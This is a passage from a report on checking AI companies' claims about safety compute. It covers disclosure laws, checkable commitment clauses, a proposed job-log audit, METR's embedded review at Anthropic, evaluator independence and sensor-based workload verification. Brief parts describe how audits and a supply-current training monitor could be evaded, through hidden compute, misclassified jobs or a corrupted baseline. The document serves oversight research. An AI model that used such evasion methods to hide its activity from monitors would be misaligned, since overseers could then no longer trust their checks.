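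An older California law is broader in that it protects any employee who tells the government or a supervisor about a suspected violation of state or federal law, which could include false advertising. Federal rules bar companies, including private ones, from obstructing staff who want to report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These rules would help an employee who knows the company gave investors a false figure for safety compute. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

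All these laws protect people who report illegal conduct or serious danger. If a company promises its researchers a fifth of its chips and then does not provide them, an employee who gives a reporter the internal figures may be breaching a confidentiality agreement without legal protection. Anonymous sources will therefore probably remain common in this field, though their claims are hard to judge.

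### Duties to provide compute and to tell the truth about it

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires a company's leadership to ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including computing resources, staff, money and information. A separate passage on model evaluations calls for compute budgets that allow long enough runs, parallel runs and repeats. This passage describes usable compute better than any percentage does, since a team whose jobs keep losing their chips can't complete long runs.

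But the code sets no minimum share and doesn't mention chip generations or preemption. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the risks of the company's models, which the company itself assesses first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies report to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only when these help to assess or reduce the risks. A European official may therefore be able to find out whether a safety team had enough chips, but the public probably can't.

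Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3 percent of that is about $1 billion.

A company can comply with SB 53 without telling anyone how many chips its safety researchers have, because the law doesn't require disclosures about compute. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and governs itself. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

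A company could still make a compute promise binding by putting it in the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow what they publish, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI wrote that framework specifically to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code, and Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the company's older safety policy. Companies seem more likely to move commitments out of enforceable documents than into them.

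OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission and give the nonprofit that oversees it the resources and staff the nonprofit reasonably needs. Both duties come from agreements it made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain lists eight topics for the first report and asks for specific numbers on the support for the Safety and Security Committee. Compute for safety researchers isn't among the eight, though the attorneys general could presumably ask about it.

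A false public claim about safety compute can have legal consequences under several laws:

- SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A claim about safety compute could fall under this rule, though courts have apparently not yet had to decide.
- Consumer protection laws, such as the one Florida is using against OpenAI, forbid deceiving customers. The state has to connect the claim to something customers cared about.
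- Securities laws forbid misleading investors about anything important to them. A safety share of 4 percent instead of 6 might not count as important. A claim that persuaded investors the company was much safer than its competitors might.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every thirteen minutes, and five percent of its compute for that quarter cost about $500 million. A company that misreported its safety share to save money would have more to fear from investors, European regulators and its own staff than from this fine.

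All these laws are much easier to apply to a statement about the past than to a promise. "We gave safety research 6 percent of our research compute last quarter" is either true or false, while "We will dedicate 20 percent" is a lie only if the company didn't mean it at the time, which is hard to prove. A company runs almost no legal risk if it publishes no figure, and the most if it publishes an exact figure with the total and the period stated. Unless a law requires disclosure, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to say as little as possible.

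## Verifying an allocation with access to logs and staff

An AI company's own records could resolve most of the questions that filings and anonymous sources leave open. The program that assigns jobs to chips has to track who submitted each job, which chips ran it and for how long. An auditor who can read those records and talk to the staff can check a claim about safety compute if the claim is specific enough to test.

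### Clauses of a checkable commitment

OpenAI's 2023 promise, as worded, could have meant very different amounts of compute. The table lists eight clauses that would make such a promise checkable, with sample wording and numbers for an imaginary company.

| Clause | Sample wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5% of all compute the company owns or rents during the period, including idle chips | The company picks a convenient total afterwards |
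| Period | Every calendar quarter | The company puts off delivery until the last year, or reports its best week |
| Unit | H100-equivalents by 16-bit arithmetic, with the conversion ratios attached | An hour on an old chip counts as much as an hour on a new one |
| Definition of safety work | Safety research only, with monitoring and mixed work on separate lines | Misuse filters and ordinary product training fill the share |
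| Minimum chip standard | At least half of the share on chips that can run the company's newest model | The team gets its whole share on the oldest cluster |
| Access to current models | The team can load each new model's weights on those chips 30 days before release | The team has good chips but can study only old models |
| Protection from preemption | No other team may interrupt a safety job during its first seven days | Long experiments never finish |
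| Remedy | The company makes up any shortfall in the next quarter, plus a tenth, and reports it publicly | Nothing happens when the company falls short |

The chip standard refers to the newest model because any chip named in the clause would become outdated. Promising a safety team H100s would have been generous in 2023, but by late 2026 the team would be two generations behind.

A company could reasonably object to the clause on preemption, because it may need every working chip to keep its service running if a data centre fails. It could keep the right to interrupt safety jobs in an emergency if it saves their progress first and returns the lost hours within, say, two weeks. An auditor could check both conditions in the scheduler's records.

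The hardest clause to write is the remedy for when a safety team doesn't get its promised compute. Extra compute next quarter doesn't help a team that needed to examine a model before its release last month. A stronger remedy would stop the company from releasing a model until the safety team has had its promised hours on it. Few companies would agree to that voluntarily, since a dispute over chip-hours could then delay a product worth billions of dollars.

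Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is what the field most needs now. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should focus on producing new evidence. Her objection applies less to compute because, although nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, chip-hours are easy to count once the parties agree on what to count.

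### From a log of jobs to a published report

Dean and Larsen have the most detailed plan for such an audit, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It has four steps.

**Logging.** The company records every job with its user, chip type, time window and chip-hours. In the sample log, one employee's training script uses 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s, and the entry names the script and its dataset. Research entries also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started it. For inference, the company logs the model and the number of tokens, and keeps the text if the customer's contract allows it. Without the text, an auditor can see how much compute a customer used but not what they used it for.

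The company converts all chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, counting mixed work as capability research. The company estimates idle compute separately.

The company publishes the resulting division, perhaps every two weeks. Along with the percentages, it gives its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects that it didn't count as capability research. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling about 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

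**Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the report.

A sample of 30 is more powerful than it may seem. Suppose a tenth of the compute in the sampled category really went to capability research. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the misclassified projects is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 percent

If only 1 percent is misclassified, the chance is 26 percent for one report but over 99 percent for a year of fortnightly reports. Someone still has to recognise the project from the company's description, which may be hard for an outsider if the description is vague.

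*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that an auditor has to establish both that the compute they can see is divided as the company claims and that there is no other compute they can't see. To start checking for hidden compute, the auditor can compare the chip-hours in the logs with the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 336 hours = 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to only 31.6 million, then 2 million chip-hours, or about 6 percent, are missing. The chip count has to come from purchase records, leases and visits to data centres, because a company that leaves a cluster out of the log could also leave it out of its inventory.

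Dean and Larsen would first put the report in the company's SB 53 framework and later move it to a channel with heavier penalties, such as its financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to want them checked internally before reporting them. This seems right, and these internal checks might be the report's most useful effect in the first year or two, when the company probably won't know exactly how it divides its own compute.

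### The same report with the chips shown

Dean and Larsen's example report gives one percentage for each use of compute, which the table repeats in its second column. The other columns add an invented breakdown for a company with 60 percent of its compute in GB200s, 30 percent in H100s and 10 percent in A100s. All figures are percentages of the company's total compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

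| Use | All chips | GB200 | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Serving customers, with the text later used for training | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuse filters | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Capability research | 64 | 43 | 18 | 3 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Idle | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

This company's safety researchers have nothing newer than an A100. A second company could divide the same 4 percent in proportion to its chip fleet, with 2.4 points on GB200s, 1.2 on H100s and 0.4 on A100s. Both companies would publish the same second column, but only the second company's safety researchers could easily work on their company's newest model.

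The breakdown would take the company very little work, since the proposed log already has a field for chip type. To keep its mix of chips secret, the company could publish only the row for safety research and leave out the totals for each chip type.

Chip type alone doesn't show whether a safety team could use the compute. A GB200 may be in a cluster where security rules prohibit the newest weights, and the log that Dean and Larsen describe doesn't record the cluster. It records the model for inference jobs but not for research jobs, so an auditor would have to work out from the code which model a safety team studied. It also doesn't record how long a job waited for chips or how often it lost them. Dean and Larsen designed the log to find capability research, for which these details matter less. Adding fields for cluster, model studied, waiting time and interruptions would adapt it to checking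 a safety commitment.

Job logs also omit experiments that never ran because a manager refused a request for chips, as OpenAI's leadership reportedly did with the Superalignment team. The auditor should therefore read the requests and refusals too, and interview safety researchers without their managers present. The auditor could ask which experiments they gave up or made smaller, and whether they could have used more chips. The answers would also help identify a team that had plenty of chips but used few because it had no experiments ready.

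The auditor could also test the allocation directly by asking the safety team, on a day the company doesn't know in advance, to start a standard experiment on the newest model using 64 chips for three days. The auditor would record when the experiment starts and whether it finishes. It would take 64 × 72 = 4,608 chip-hours, about 0.01 percent of the chip-hours available to a company with 100,000 chips over two weeks.

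### An error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under great pressure to cheat. They list at least seven kinds of attack on it. A company's report can be wrong because the log omits some compute or contains false entries, because the company uses compute that belongs to someone else, or because it misclassifies capability research. The last two particularly worry them because they can happen without anyone deciding to lie. For example, a research manager whose team is close to its limit has a reason to see a borderline project as safety work. Dean and Larsen would have the company state explicitly that it doesn't use others' compute or misclassify capability research.

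They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure of this kind. To reach this figure, they started from the attacks on the basic procedure, added measures against them and judged how much error would remain. No company has yet gone through such an audit, so the figure is a forecast. In the post accompanying the proposal, Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

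An error of 6 percent is tolerable for checking a cap on capability research, but it could be larger than the entire safety share. The table gives the worst case for three reported figures, in which the log is missing 6 units of compute for every 100 it records and all the missing compute went to capability research.

| The company reports | True figure if 6 units are missing from the log | True figure if up to 6 units are in the wrong category |
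|---|---|---|
| Safety research, 4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Safety research, 25% | 23.6% | 19% |
| Capability research, 15% | 19.8% | 21% |

Even in the worst case, a company that reports 15 percent for capability research would still be far below the 66 percent in Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap. With Gan's square root, its research would go about 18 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow. But if a company reports 4 percent for safety, an auditor with this margin of error couldn't rule out that the true figure is zero.

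Hidden compute barely changes a small safety share because it only adds to the total. In the example, the share falls from 4 percent to 4 ÷ 106 = 3.8 percent. So an auditor who only needs to confirm the safety share can spend less time looking for secret clusters and more time reading what the company calls safety research, which is much less work. On Meta's research clusters, a small minority of large jobs used most of the chip time. If a company's safety jobs are roughly similar, an auditor could read the largest tenth of them and cover most of the compute. The error on a 4 percent share might then be a few tenths of a percentage point instead of 6 points, apart from honest disagreement about mixed work.

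### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing to such an audit so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which evaluators tried to find out how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, rather than how much compute its safety teams get. Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

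Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. With a team that size, an auditor would have five person-weeks for each of Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports. That is probably enough to examine a few dozen large jobs closely, but not to inspect data centres as well.

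METR doesn't appear to have examined how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and other uses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes "training compute in each domain" and measurements of several stages of training, but no breakdown of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. METR may have seen such a breakdown in the material it couldn't publish, though it wouldn't have needed one to answer its question.

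METR used internal compute figures to test whether Anthropic's progress had sped up because the company had begun to increase its training compute more quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled this out. Outsiders can therefore get compute records from a leading company and draw a definite conclusion from them, which was not obvious a year earlier.

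The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement implied a clearer gap than the private figures supported, though it wasn't false. A company could similarly round the share of compute it gives to safety in its own favour, and only someone with the original figures would notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that METR staff had the private version and a large amount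 of other unpublished data.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions in November. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had made redactions for Anthropic and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try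 the unreleased models itself.

Redaction would do less damage to an audit of the safety share than to work like METR's, whose conclusion depended on weighing many kinds of evidence with several plausible interpretations. An auditor of compute could publish a percentage, the method and the margin of error, and keep the number of chips secret. Anthropic has published its own estimate of 6 percent for one week in July, so it evidently doesn't consider such a percentage too sensitive. But redacting the descriptions of individual safety projects would still be a problem, because readers need them to judge the classification for themselves.

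### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access like its employees have. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. That description would cover a promise about safety compute if Anthropic made one.

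According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

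These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information that the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. The company offers access for evaluators in place of public disclosure, which is a fair reason to let them see how compute is divided and report on it. It also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

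Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. An audit of compute would be closer to accounting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government funds, but neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

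Critics don't think METR is independent enough either, though it takes no payment from Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. METR discloses the social ties, and it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges says accountants would have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they check. Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks makes the current arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

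Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page set of independence rules. Evaluators must disclose a current job at the company they are evaluating, but not a recent job there or an offer of a future one. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The assessment mentions the talks, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

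He also notes that OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The rules would require Goodfire to disclose a stake held by a competitor, but wouldn't prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

None of these critics has shown that a conflict of interest changed a finding. METR also criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its public wording in November, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Cotra's standard is still sensible. Readers may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard questions. An audit of compute could come fairly close to meeting that standard. If two auditors apply the same rules to the same log and get different figures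 for safety's share of compute, at least one has made a mistake that the other can find. Conflicts of interest would matter most for mixed work, where the auditor has to decide what a project was for.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SB 813, which California passed in 2026, provides for the state to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. Evaluators therefore depend on companies for compute even when they take no fee. In his second essay on slowing AI development, Amodei lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke, which they don't have now.

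### What cloud records and sensors can distinguish

A company writes its own log, so an auditor will want some evidence that the company doesn't control. Cloud providers have part of it. To send a correct bill, a provider has to know how many chips of each type a customer rented and for how long, and this alone can rule out a very large training run. At full speed, 1,000 H100s can do at most

1,000 × 336 × 3,600 × 989 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

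in two weeks, about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model. A company that rents from several providers would have to let the auditor combine their records, since each provider sees only its own part. A bill also doesn't reveal whether the chips were training a model or running one.

Physical measurements can often reveal whether a chip is being used for training or inference. Training repeats the same steps in a regular cycle, while inference follows users' requests, so the chip draws electricity in a different pattern for each. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current while the chip was idle, training or running inference.

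Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and inference), so that anything unusual would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

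That false alarm rate is good for one chip but hard to manage across a whole fleet. With one sensor per chip and the same rate everywhere, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain, because Kimpson observed only one false alarm. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. Leaving some of that work out causes constant alarms that everyone notices, but if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor may miss forbidden training without any sign of trouble.

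Sensor readings also can't show who the inference is for. A chip used for capability research, running only a model's practice attempts for reinforcement learning, may look much like one that serves customers.

Other designs would check the content of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system with taps on the network connections of the company's servers and a separate, secure environment for the audit. The auditor repeats some of the declared computations there and checks whether the results match. This check could help detect false log entries by confirming whether a job ran as described. The company can rely on the environment to release only a report in a format both sides have agreed on.

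Much of this research is meant for agreements between countries, where inspectors can expect less cooperation than an auditor whom a company has invited. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements and ways to verify them. A typical claim to prove, given in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that certain compute is used only for inference, not training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools aren't ready for use today. So for the next year or two, an audit of a safety share will have to rely mainly on logs, invoices and interviews.

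The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. This is plausible for the amount and for the split between training and inference. But better sensors won't let inspectors verify the split between safety and capability research, because the two can consist of exactly the same computation.

Suppose two researchers at one company each fine-tune the same model on 64 H100s for a day. One trains it to hide a flaw, so that colleagues can test whether their audits find it. The other trains it to write better code. Both use the same training program and the same number of examples, all of the same length. The cloud provider bills the same amount for each job, and the two jobs draw similar electrical current. An auditor who repeated the computation could confirm that each job ran as declared,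 but not learn its purpose. To tell the jobs apart, the auditor has to read the datasets and find out what the company did with each model afterwards.
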